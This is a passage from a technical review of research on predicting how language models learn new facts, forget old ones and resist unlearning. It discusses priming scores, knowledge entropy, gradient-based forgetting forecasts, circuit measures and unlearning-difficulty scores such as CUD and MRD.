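The answer's prior probability can also predict how learning a fact will affect the model's answers on other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues taught models one short text at a time (*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, 2025). One text described hurricanes and ended by saying that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model sometimes gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin, an effect the researchers call priming.

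They wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of another language model, 110 for each of twelve keywords. The texts ranged from plain facts to scrambled words. For each one, they started from the original model, inserted the text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, and compared the keyword's probability before and after in sentences on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid T_j)}$$

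Here $k$ is the keyword and $T_1, \dots, T_n$ are unfinished sentences such as "The color of sand typically is". A score of 10 means the keyword became ten times as likely on average.

Sun and colleagues then compared eight measures taken before learning, including the text's length, its readability, the model's overall loss on it, and the probability the model gave the keyword where it appeared in the text. The keyword's probability correlated best with priming. Texts in which that probability was below about 0.001 tended to cause priming, and those above that level caused very little. The pattern appeared in PALM-2, Gemma and Llama models. In one of the PALM-2 models, it also held after as few as three appearances of the text, when the text was in only one of every 20 batches.

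This correlation avoids the shared-term problem that affects learning and forgetting degrees. The prior probability used for prediction comes from the taught text, while the one in the denominator of the priming score comes from the test sentences. All 110 texts with the same keyword share those test sentences and therefore have the same denominators, so the denominators can't produce the relationship within each keyword.

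The researchers also tested the effect of changing a keyword's prior probability. For each keyword, they took the four texts that had caused the most priming and had a language model rewrite them so that a related word came first. One rewrite describes a banana as "a bright red-orange color" before it mentions vermilion. This made the keyword much less surprising. Median priming fell by 75% in PALM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

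Some fall was likely anyway, because texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score lower when the experiment is repeated. But in PALM-2, two other kinds of rewriting reduced priming less, which suggests that the lower surprise had an effect of its own. Sun and colleagues write that "the mechanism still eludes us". Texts that the model memorised more strongly during the first few training steps also caused more priming in PALM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

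This forecast uses the model's output, not a circuit. It predicts side effects rather than how long the model will keep the fact, since the researchers tested each model right after it learned the text. A developer could use it to find sentences in new training text that are likely to spread into unrelated answers, and rewrite them before training. Together with the results on medical codes, it suggests that surprising facts are both slower to learn and more disruptive, but no study here measured both outcomes on the same facts.

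The forecast may also depend on the training method. When the researchers undid the largest 8% of the weight changes from training, median priming fell by 96% in PALM-2, while the model's memory of the text stayed largely intact. A threshold found under ordinary training may not apply to training that discards the largest changes.

### Knowledge entropy

A property of the whole model can exist before any new fact arrives. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, proposed one based on the feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

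$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, v_i$$

The vectors $v_i$, which the researchers call memory vectors, are part of the model's weights, and the coefficients $c_i$ depend on the input $x$. To compute knowledge entropy, the researchers average the size of each coefficient over a large sample of text, convert the averages within each layer into shares $p_{l,i}$ that add up to one, and sum over the layers:

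$$H = -\sum_{l} \sum_{i} p_{l,i} \log p_{l,i}$$

Like circuit entropy, knowledge entropy is low when a few items dominate, but it describes how the whole model uses its memory vectors and isn't tied to one task. Circuit entropy fell as models got better at recalling new facts, whereas Kim and colleagues associate low knowledge entropy with poor learning.

Their reason is that the size of each update depends on the coefficient:

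$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = c_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{FFN}(x)}$$

A vector with a large coefficient changes a lot. If a model uses the same few vectors for nearly everything, learning new facts will keep changing them, which could overwrite both older knowledge and the new facts.

To test this, the researchers trained checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with one- and seven-billion-parameter versions, each on about 210 million tokens of text, mostly medical abstracts. They mixed in 130 paragraphs of invented facts. They measured acquisition as the percentage improvement in the log-probability of those facts, and forgetting as the percentage fall in average accuracy on six tests of science and common sense. Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the original training. Its correlation with acquisition was 0.94, and with forgetting −0.96.

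These correlations are limited evidence. Judging by the reported p-values, they apparently come from about ten checkpoints, all from the same kind of training run, and anything that changes steadily during training would produce similar correlations. Kim and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's attention and of its next-token predictions also fell throughout training. The learning rate may matter too. OLMo's learning rate declines during its original training, so restarting every checkpoint at the same high rate means a larger increase for the later ones.

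Their results at a lower learning rate give some support to this explanation. The table shows percentages for the one-billion-parameter model:

| | 118,000 steps | 369,000 steps | 554,000 steps | 738,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition, main learning rate | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Acquisition, a quarter of that rate | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| Forgetting, main learning rate | 10.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 19.5 |
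| Forgetting, a quarter of that rate | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 7.3 |

At the lower rate, the last checkpoint learned slightly more than the first, although its knowledge entropy was lower. Forgetting still increased. In Pythia, another open family of models, knowledge entropy also fell during training, but acquisition improved, so a forecast based on knowledge entropy would have been wrong. The researchers think acquisition improved because Pythia's training ended before the point where it starts to decline.

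An intervention provides better evidence because it compares versions of the same checkpoint, so training stage can't explain the differences. Kim and colleagues took the half of the memory vectors in each layer with the smallest average coefficients and scaled the weights that produce those coefficients. In the final checkpoint, raising the coefficients to the layer's average or higher generally improved acquisition and reduced forgetting, while scaling them to only half the average made both worse. This supports the idea that inactive vectors limit learning.

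The modified model still did worse than earlier checkpoints with similar knowledge entropy, so something else must also change during training. The same treatment lowered the final scores of models from early and middle checkpoints. Knowledge entropy may therefore help a developer choose which checkpoint to train further, but it has one value for the whole model, so it can't predict which facts that model will learn.

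The mechanism does suggest a measure for single facts. Before training, a researcher could run the sentence for a new fact through the model and record which memory vectors have large coefficients. The researcher could then measure how much these vectors overlap with those of the other facts in the training text, and with those of facts the model already knows. Overlap is probably more informative than how concentrated the coefficients are, because two facts can each rely on a few vectors without sharing any. If the explanation of Kim and colleagues is right, overlap with the other facts in the training text should predict which new facts the model learns badly, and overlap with known facts should predict which old facts it loses.

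## Forecasting which facts later training will damage

The experiments of O'Neill and colleagues suggested that forgetting depends on the later update as well as on the old fact. A forecast of forgetting therefore has to consider both the old fact and the new data, but a measure of the old fact's circuit gives information only about the old fact.

### How one training step changes an old answer

The dependence on pairs follows from the arithmetic of a single training step. Let $f(x)$ be the list of logits a model gives after prompt $x$, and let $J_i$ be the table of gradients that shows how fast each logit after a new example $x_i$ changes with each weight. One step on $x_i$ changes the weights by

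$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, J_i^{\top} g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. If the step is small, the logits after an old example $x_j$ change by

$$\Delta f(x_j) \approx J_j\,\Delta\theta = -\eta\, J_j J_i^{\top} g_i = -\eta\,\Theta(x_j, x_i)\, g_i$$

The kernel $\Theta(x_j, x_i) = J_j J_i^{\top}$ measures how much the two examples' gradients overlap. The same formula gives the new example's own change, $\Delta f(x_i) \approx -\eta\,\Theta(x_i, x_i)\, g_i$. Solving that for $g_i$ and substituting gives

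$$\Delta f(x_j) \approx \Theta(x_j, x_i)\,\Theta(x_i, x_i)^{-1}\,\Delta f(x_i)$$

So the old example receives a share of the new example's change, and the share depends on both examples.

The formula becomes simple if training changes only the model's last layer, which turns an internal state $h$ into logits. For answers of one token,

$$\Delta f(x_j) = \frac{h_j \cdot h_i}{h_i \cdot h_i}\,\Delta f(x_i)$$

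Suppose the new fact is that one person lives in Lyon and the old fact is that another lives in Paris, with states $h_i = (2, 1)$ and $h_j = (1, 1)$. The share is 3/5. If the step raises "Lyon" by 2 and lowers "Paris" by 1 on the new prompt, it raises "Lyon" by 1.2 and lowers "Paris" by 0.6 on the old one. If "Paris" led by 1.5 on the old prompt, it now trails by 0.3, and the model gets the old fact wrong. With $h_j = (1, -2)$, the share would be zero and the scores on the old prompt would not change. With the original states, if the second person also lived in Lyon, the step would strengthen the old fact.

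*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) bases a set of forecasts on this relation. In one example, after the researchers corrected an answer by Google's FLAN-T5 to a question about research methods, the model no longer recognised two questions about losing weight quickly as duplicates. The correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 on the research-methods question, which did no harm there because neither word was a likely answer. On the weight-loss question, the same logits fell by 0.26 and 0.40. "Duplicates" had led "not" by only 0.07, so its larger fall changed the answer.

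The example also shows how precise a forecast has to be. The old question received about 8% of the change for one word and 11% for the other. If it had received 10% for both, the lead would have shrunk by 0.04 and the answer would have stayed right.

### What a score for the old fact alone can capture

Write the forgetting of old fact $j$ after update $i$ as

$$z_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

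Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the extra damage update $i$ does to all facts, $b_j$ is the average vulnerability of fact $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the effect specific to that pair. Circuit density, or any other score that depends only on the old fact, can capture $b_j$ but not how $c_{ij}$ changes between updates. If one fact loses 10 points after training on medical text and none after legal text, and another does the reverse, both have the same average loss, and no such score can be used to predict which one a given update will damage.

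Yao and colleagues always used the same invented biographies for the later training in their studies of circuit shape. With a single update, $b_j$ and $c_{ij}$ can't be separated, so the correlation of about 0.46 between density and forgetting could mean that dense circuits are fragile in general or only when a model trains on biographies. Repeating the later stage with several unrelated texts would distinguish the two.

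### Forecasting from past forgetting

Jin and Ren worked with BART0, which has 400 million parameters, and two sizes of FLAN-T5, with 780 million and 3 billion. They took 100 examples from each of 36 tasks in the models' earlier training and kept those the model answered correctly. Then they found questions it got wrong in other tasks, corrected one error at a time with 30 to 100 training steps, and recorded which old examples the model now got wrong. Their forecasters predicted, for each pair of correction and old example, whether the model would forget the example. They fitted the forecasters on one set of corrections and tested them on another.

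A correction usually made the model forget between 1% and 10% of the old examples, so always answering "not forgotten" would be right most of the time. Jin and Ren therefore scored the forecasts by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged examples that the model really forgot) and recall $R$ (the share of forgotten examples that the forecaster flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

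If the model forgets 5% of the examples, predicting that it will forget every example gives an F1 of about 10 out of 100.

Their baseline ignores the new example. It flags an old example if enough of the earlier corrections made the model forget it. Two other forecasters predict the change in the old example's logits, using either the model's own final-layer states or a trained encoder in place of the kernel. The last forecaster skips the logits and estimates the probability of forgetting directly:

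$$P(\text{forgotten}) = \sigma(h_j \cdot h_i + b_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, $h_i$ and $h_j$ come from a trained encoder, and $b_j$ is the log odds that past corrections made the model forget example $j$. These are the F1 scores for BART0 and the smaller FLAN-T5:

| Forecaster | BART0, last layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5, last layer trained | FLAN-T5, all weights trained |
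|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past forgetting only | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
| Logits, model's own states | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Logits, trained encoder | 73.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 40.9 |
| Direct, trained encoder | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

When later training changes only the last layer, the correct kernel can be computed from the model's own states, and an untrained forecaster that uses it does well. When training changes all the weights, that forecaster scores far below the baseline, which predicts from past forgetting. The direct forecaster does best in this setting, but it beats the baseline by 11 points on BART0 and only 3 on FLAN-T5. On a larger FLAN-T5, trained through a small set of added weights, its lead is 1.6 points.

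The direct forecaster's lead was also modest when the corrections came from kinds of task absent from the fitting data. On BART0, it scored about 50, against 46 for past forgetting, and dropped to 35 without the term $b_j$. The record of which old examples are fragile carried over fairly well to new kinds of task, but what the forecaster had learned about pairs carried over poorly. This is encouraging for circuit measures because they could capture average fragility.

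However, every old example in the test had already been through many corrections, and $b_j$ came from that record. Jin and Ren tested their forecasters on new updates, but not on old examples that lacked such a record. A fact the model has only just learned has no record, so a circuit measure might be useful for it, even if the measure could never predict better than $b_j$ where a record exists.

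### Which examples a model forgets together

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, went on to study larger updates and decoder-only models, the kind now in general use. They trained separate copies of both sizes of OLMo on each of 85 tasks, and recorded how much the log-perplexity (the model's average loss per token) rose on about 140,000 documents from its original training data. That gives a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. They then approximated the table with a few components:

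$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{jk}$$

With one component ($r = 1$), the amount a document is forgotten is a number for the task multiplied by a number for the document, so the order of documents from most to least damaged is the same for every harmful task. With more components, this order can differ between tasks.

One component accounted for more than half of the variance in forgetting in OLMo, and three accounted for at least 69%. Three components would account for only about 4% of the variance in a table of random noise of the same size, so the forgetting table has a lot of structure. Part of the variance comes from some tasks doing more damage overall, so a single score for each document couldn't explain quite as much as one component does. Still, the result suggests that documents' average vulnerability is a large part of forgetting.

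A few components may explain less of the forgetting in better models. In a version of the paper from late 2025, Jin and Ren compare several model families on the same 19 tasks. Three components accounted for over 88% of the variance in forgetting in Pythia and MPT, about 75% in OLMo-7B, and about 65% in the newer OLMo2. In a table of pure noise with 19 rows, three components would account for about 16%. Within a family, forgetting was about as complicated in larger models as in smaller ones, or more so.

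They then tried to fill in the table for tasks the model hadn't trained on before. After training on each new task, they measured forgetting on 30 old examples and used the results to predict forgetting on the rest. For questions that an instruction-tuned version of OLMo had answered correctly, the component model reached an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. An additive model, which gives each task one number and each example another, reached 55.8. On test tasks of a different kind, the additive model was slightly ahead, at 43.6 to 42.9. An updated version of their earlier encoder method scored 55.5 on the first set of tasks and 43.0 on the second. The component model had a clearer advantage in predicting the rise in log-perplexity in MPT, where its error was 22% smaller than the additive model's.

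These predictions use some outcomes of the update they are predicting, because the 30 examples are measured on the model after training (or, in a variant Jin and Ren tested, after the first 10% of training). But the additive model uses those examples only to move all its predictions for a task up or down. It ranks the old examples by their history alone, so the ranking is available before the update starts. The additive model is a strong rival to a circuit measure, though building it takes dozens of earlier training runs.

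### Why similarity predicts so little

Given the formula for one training step, gradient overlap should also predict forgetting. Jin and Ren tested gradient overlap, text similarity and representation similarity on OLMo-1B. None of the three had a correlation with actual forgetting above 0.1 in absolute value.

One of those measures multiplies an old document's gradient by the actual change in weights from training, so it requires no prediction of the update. Its correlation with forgetting was −0.003. This suggests that the linear approximation, which is accurate for a small step, becomes inaccurate over a whole training run.

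Curvature is a likely reason. If earlier training has brought the old loss to a minimum, its gradient is zero and the leading term is

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that training on a new task tends to move the weights in the directions where the old loss curves most, and that this can make forgetting about a thousand times worse than a random change would. The damage still depends on the pair, but a forecaster would need to know how the new update lines up with the old loss's curvature. Exact formulas are of little help here, since, as *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, most of them cover linear models trained with squared error.

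Gradient overlap has done better in some settings. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports what models forgot when trained on questions they had answered wrongly. Among the questions they had answered correctly whose gradients opposed those of the training questions, most of the forgetting was in the third with the strongest opposition, with much less in the third with the weakest. This comparison leaves out the middle third and every question whose gradient agreed with those of the training questions, so the contrast can be clear even if the correlation over all pairs is weak. The linear approximation may also be more accurate for short answers than for documents of up to 2,048 tokens.

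### Two cheaper measures

A developer could also forecast forgetting from the model's loss on an old example before it was specifically trained on that example. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this with OLMo-2-7B, which was trained to follow instructions and then on 52 million tokens of chemistry text. Across 50,000 of the instruction examples, the model forgot more on those where its loss had been higher before instruction training. Among examples with the same loss just before the chemistry training, the model forgot roughly a quarter as much on those that were already familiar before instruction training as on those that were not.

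That comparison is relevant to the reported trade-off between learning and forgetting. In the notation of the earlier sections, it holds $s_1$ fixed and varies $s_0$. The unfamiliar examples must have gained more during instruction tuning to reach the same loss, and they then lost more. Because $s_1$ is the same in both groups, the shared term can't explain the difference. So recent gains do seem to be more fragile, at least for instruction examples and a single update. This may not help predict which invented concepts a model will forget, since they all start out unfamiliar.

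The other measure concerns pairs. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the model as a store in which the representation of a subject serves as a key to its facts. To a first approximation, learning that subject $j$ has answer $a$ changes the store's weights by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_j^{\top}$$

where $k_j$ is the subject's key, $u_a$ the vector for the answer, and $\bar u$ the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. When the model then looks up an older fact with key $k_h$, the output shifts by $\eta\,(u_a - \bar u)(k_j \cdot k_h)$. The answer determines how large the disturbance is, and the overlap of the keys determines which old facts receive it. Under further approximations, forgetting should rise with the total overlap between an old fact and all the new ones, and fall with the margin by which the old answer leads.

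Four conditions with different keys ranked in the same order by overlap in the model before training as by forgetting afterwards. Four conditions would match by chance one time in 24, so the result is suggestive but far from a forecast for single facts. Measuring overlap takes one run of the model per subject, which is much less computation than extracting a circuit.

Yao and colleagues compared circuit shape with edge scores, random graphs and gradient size, but not with past forgetting, original loss or key overlap.

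### Interference between similar concepts

The pairwise evidence most closely related to circuits comes from another experiment with the invented concepts. For each test concept, Yao and colleagues ranked all the others by how similar their facts were, using a separate model that turns text into vectors. They then trained GPT-2 Large on the concept together with the 100 most similar concepts, 100 from the middle of the ranking, or the 100 least similar. The average probability of the right answer was 0.575 with the most similar concepts, 0.672 with the middle group and 0.759 with the least similar.

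Similar concepts often share words, which could have caused the difference. Objects in the most similar group covered 19.3% of the test concept's objects, compared with 0.3% in the least similar group. Yao and colleagues therefore built groups of 75 companions for 100 of the concepts. The groups had the same mix of relations, and two of them shared no object words with the test concept. With no shared object words, similar companions still lowered the probability by 11.6 percentage points compared with dissimilar ones, and the effect appeared for 79% of the concepts. Shared objects helped slightly, by 2.2 points. This fits the formula for a single step, in which overlap harms when the answers differ and helps when they agree.

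The controlled result is convincing without the researchers' claim that similarity accounts for about 60% of the original gap. To get that percentage, they divided the 11.6-point effect of similarity in the controlled experiment by the 18.5-point gap in the uncontrolled one, which had more companions and a less even mix of relations. In the controlled experiment, the gap including shared words was 9.4 points, smaller than the effect of similarity alone.

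The same order appeared in the three newer models, with smaller gaps. In the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA, the average probabilities in the first experiment were almost equal, at 85.1%, 85.8% and 86.7%. Yao and colleagues then used only 20 companions per group and repeated their sentences to keep the amount of text the same. With this change, a gap appeared early in training, peaked around the middle and narrowed towards the end. At this model size, similar companions mainly slowed learning and had less effect on the final result.

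To look for a cause, the researchers compared the circuits of concepts that had been trained together. Pairs of similar concepts tended to share a moderate proportion of their edges, while less similar pairs shared a smaller proportion, which varied more from pair to pair. The researchers suggest that similar concepts compete for the same pathways.

This is plausible, but the comparison is between groups. Yao and colleagues don't report whether pairs with more circuit overlap interfered more than equally similar pairs with less. Similar concepts could have overlapping circuits because some of them have the same answers, and could interfere because the model confuses their names. Together, these would produce the observed pattern without any competition for pathways. Running the comparison on the groups with no shared words would at least remove the effect of shared answers.

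The model also trained on the test concept and its companions together, so the result shows how well it learned the concept alongside them, not how well it would retain the concept afterwards. To measure forgetting, the model would have to learn the concept first and the companions later. The overlap between the concept's circuit and the edges that matter for the companions, measured before the model trains on the companions, would then be a forecast that takes both the concept and its companions into account.

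*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) argues that tasks interfere most when they use the same internal features in conflicting ways, and little when they use separate features or agree closely. Forgetting would then be highest at intermediate similarity, so a forecast shouldn't assume that more similarity always means more damage. The invented concepts may all fall in the range where forgetting increases with similarity, because even the most similar ones have different names and mostly different answers.

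Yao and colleagues also compared circuits in their experiment that trained a model on one kind of fact and then another. They measured how much the first kind helped the model learn the second, not how much the second damaged the first. The more the first kind helped, the less the final circuit resembled the one formed when biographies came first, with a rank correlation of −0.76 over the 20 ordered pairs. Both circuits come from the end of training, so their similarity can be measured only after the transfer has happened. The 20 pairs also reuse the same five kinds of fact, so they provide less information than 20 independent cases would.

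### Circuit stability and circuit vulnerability

Two conference papers from 2026 link forgetting to circuits more directly. *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* proposes that a model forgets a task when its circuits become less stable across the parts of that task, and that they become more stable during grokking, the sudden change from memorising training examples to handling new ones.

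Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives a formal definition of this kind of stability. Let $c_s(e)$ be the rise in loss on subtask $s$ when a researcher disables edge $e$. Every edge keeps its score, so there is no threshold to choose. Stability is the average rank correlation between the edge scores of two randomly chosen subtasks:

$$\text{stability} = E_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big]$$

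For a strict test, Sun takes the lowest value across several ways of dividing the task. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the edge scores for addition depended on whether the shorter or longer number came first. Swapping the numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the sum is the same.

The evidence on forgetting comes from Llama-3.2-1B and covers factual retrieval, logical and commonsense reasoning, and bias tests. It supports the hypothesis that circuit stability falls when the model forgets, but a drop at that point describes forgetting and doesn't predict it. Stability could serve as a warning only if it began to fall while accuracy was still intact. Factual retrieval also counts as one task, so the result doesn't separate facts the model keeps from facts it loses. A version for single concepts could treat different wordings as the subtasks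 and test whether an update mainly damages concepts whose circuits were unstable beforehand.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for producing correct answers of its own. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's other abilities but taught the science more slowly.

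For each version of the model, the researchers found a circuit of attention heads by learning a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for each head. They call a head vulnerable if

$$m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta$$

that is, if its mask value after supervised fine-tuning is lower than after reinforcement learning by more than a margin $\delta$. This "differential circuit vulnerability" requires both trained models, so it can't forecast what either kind of training will do. It also concerns attention heads and whole abilities, such as commonsense reasoning or following instructions, and no individual facts.

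The original circuit had 297 heads. Reinforcement learning kept about 68% of them and supervised fine-tuning about 52%. Circuits this large would share many heads by chance. The model has 576 heads, and the circuit after supervised fine-tuning has about 265, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original heads, only slightly below the 52% that supervised fine-tuning kept.

The circuits also come from chemistry questions, while the forgetting was in other abilities. The study therefore shows that the training method that disturbed the chemistry circuit less also did less damage to other abilities, but it doesn't show what happened to the circuits for the damaged abilities. The two methods are also hard to compare directly, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe applying reinforcement learning to the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

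One of their analyses tested whether a head's importance was related to how much it later changed. They measured importance as the drop in the right answer's log-probability when they disrupted the head, and change as the difference in the head's mask value after training. The correlation was −0.125 for supervised fine-tuning, which is within the range of chance, and 0.022 for reinforcement learning. In this model, a head's importance gave almost no indication of how much training would change it.

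## Predicting which facts resist deliberate removal

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private details about a person, without harming the rest. Researchers can test whether a circuit score predicts which facts resist removal by computing it on the original model, grouping facts by score, and comparing how well unlearning works in each group.

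One common method, GradDiff, trains on two sets of examples at once. It raises the loss on a forget set, which holds the unwanted knowledge, and keeps the loss low on a retain set. With $\ell(x)$ for the loss on example $x$, training minimises

$$-E_{\text{forget}}[\ell(x)] + \alpha\,E_{\text{retain}}[\ell(x)]$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strongly training protects the retain set.

### A difficulty score built from circuits

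Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD), which dates from 2026, gives each sample a number between 0 and 1, and higher numbers predict harder removal. A sample is one question with its answer. The developers first extract a circuit for every sample, from edge scores of the kind EAP-IG produces. They then run an optimisation on the unlearning loss to find the samples that are easiest and hardest to remove, and merge the circuits of each group into a reference circuit. If $s_E$ is the similarity between a sample's circuit and the easy reference, and $s_H$ its similarity to the hard one, then

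$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

A sample with $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.4$ scores $0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25$, which predicts fairly easy removal.

The formula uses only the ratio of the two distances, so a sample with similarities of 0.98 and 0.94 also scores 0.25. If extracting the circuit again lowered the first similarity by 0.02 and raised the second by 0.02, this sample's score would rise to 0.5, but the first example's would rise only to 0.275. The score will be noisy if most circuits resemble both references, which is likely when much of each circuit is general-purpose.

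The developers tested CUD on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, using versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They compared TOFU's default forget set with one made of high-scoring samples and one made of low-scoring samples. Higher numbers are better in every column:

| Forget set | Removal | Retained knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
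| Predicted hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| Predicted easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |

With two other measures of circuit similarity, the removal scores were 45.0 and 47.2 for the hard set, and 61.5 and 60.2 for the easy set. The gap was wider when the developers removed data from recommendation systems built on language models. With GPT-2, the scores were 56.2 for the hard set and 83.5 for the easy set.

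So the CUD score separates groups of samples, and it is better at finding those that are hard to remove than those that are unusually easy, at least compared with TOFU's default set. These results are averages over selected sets, so they don't show how well CUD ranks individual facts.

### What the score may be measuring

CUD is described as a score available before unlearning, but its reference circuits come from optimising the unlearning loss on the same pool of samples, so the score already contains part of the outcome. A sample used to build the hard reference will resemble that reference, and is already known to be hard. A real forecast would require building the references from some samples and scoring others.

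The scores also depend somewhat on the loss used in that optimisation. Replacing GradDiff's loss with that of another method, UNDIAL, produced scores that had a correlation of 0.76 with the originals. If the scores follow bell curves, the two versions would rank a random pair of samples in the same order a little under 80% of the time.

Longer samples did not get higher scores (the correlation with length was −0.02). To check for an effect of wording, the developers listed the most common words and word pairs in the samples behind each reference circuit, and found no shared topic. But most of the word pairs are parts of authors' names. "Kalkidan Abera" appears 20 times in the hard samples and at most 8 times in the easy ones, where it is not among the ten most common pairs. Difficulty may therefore cluster by author, perhaps because the model learned some authors better than others. If so,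 a test on new samples should also use new authors.

Neither check deals with how strongly the model had memorised each sample. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) shows how to separate this from the difficulty of the text itself. Let $p_S$ be the average probability that models trained on all the data give a sample, and $p_{-F}$ the average for models trained without the forget set. Then

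$$\text{memorisation} = \log p_S - \log p_{-F}$$

The sample's difficulty is its average loss under the models that never saw the forget set. Suppose a trained model gives two answers a probability of 0.9 each, but without the forget set it would have given the first 0.3 and the second 0.003. Their memorisation scores would be 1.1 and 5.7. The second answer depends far more on the examples that unlearning targets, although the trained model is equally likely to give either.

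A simpler control would be the removal score of each set before unlearning. The results for TOFU include a single starting value of 22.0. If the model knew the hard samples better to begin with, their removal score started lower and could finish lower even if unlearning changed every sample's score by the same amount. Studies of forgetting have the same problem with the score after learning, $s_1$.

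### Deep circuits and shallow ones

The developers also report that the model relies on early and middle layers for easy samples, and on paths closer to the output for hard ones. For example, an edge from the third feed-forward layer to the seventh was in the circuits of 47% of easy samples and 23% of hard ones. An edge from the tenth feed-forward layer directly to the logits was in the circuits of 20% of easy samples and 36% of hard ones.

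These differences are suggestive at best. If each group has 75 samples, which is consistent with all the percentages, the 24-point gap is about three standard errors. The ten edges listed as typical of hard samples differ by only 7 to 17 points, and the smallest gaps are about one standard error. The model has more than 380,000 possible edges, so a search for the largest differences would find some by chance. If the two groups come from CUD scores, their circuits must differ, because the score sorts samples by which reference circuit they resemble.

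Easy samples also shared more of their edges with one another. The developers infer that easy facts have compact circuits, which unlearning can disrupt at a few points, while hard facts have redundant ones. Sharing doesn't establish compactness, since large circuits can also have many edges in common. The inference is also hard to reconcile with the findings of Yao and colleagues, who likewise treat dense circuits as redundant but found that concepts with dense circuits lost more in later training. Redundancy might protect a fact against deliberate removal and expose it to incidental damage, but nobody has measured both effects in the same circuits.

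### Frequent facts are harder to remove

How often the model saw a fact is a predictor that takes much less compute. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating one group's biographies ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models answered new questions about both groups almost equally well, with around 80% accuracy.

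Krishnan and colleagues then trained the models to stop answering questions about one group or the other. In the smallest model, with employers as the target, the question score fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography to continue, it retained about 20 points more for the frequent people. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models, which suppressed answers to questions but kept more of the biographies.

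Because the people are invented and interchangeable, this is good evidence that exposure itself makes facts harder to remove. The two groups had almost the same accuracy before unlearning, so the result also shows that this accuracy is a weak control for memory strength. The extra biographies used new wordings, however, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. The distinction could matter, because O'Neill and colleagues' models retained facts taught through repeated statements differently from facts taught through varied examples.

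The pattern also appeared in OLMo-7B with real facts about capitals, books and other subjects. Krishnan and colleagues measured a fact's frequency by counting how often its subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the model's training text. China and Beijing did so about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the rarer facts more thoroughly. Even when it stopped giving the answers to frequent facts, it could still classify those facts as true or false almost perfectly.

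Frequency can't explain the CUD results in quite this way, since TOFU's fictional authors shouldn't appear in the model's original training text. For real facts, though, a circuit score would have to predict better than this kind of count.

### Two scores that disagree

Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD), which Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, introduced, needs no circuit. It adds small random noise $\delta$ to all the model's weights $\theta$ and measures how much the sample's log-probabilities change:

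$$\text{MRD}(x) = \left|\,E_{\delta} \sum_t \frac{P_t(\theta) - P_t(\theta + \delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\,\right|$$

Here $P_t$ is the log-probability of the sample's $t$-th token. A small value of the measure means that the model's memory of the sample withstands noise, which should make the sample hard to remove. The idea comes from the observation that patients' long-term memories tend to survive minor brain injuries.

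Feng and colleagues found that samples with lower MRD needed more unlearning updates, and that different unlearning methods ranked the samples similarly. However, they used only ten samples from each of two tasks. With ten samples, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.34 to 0.95.

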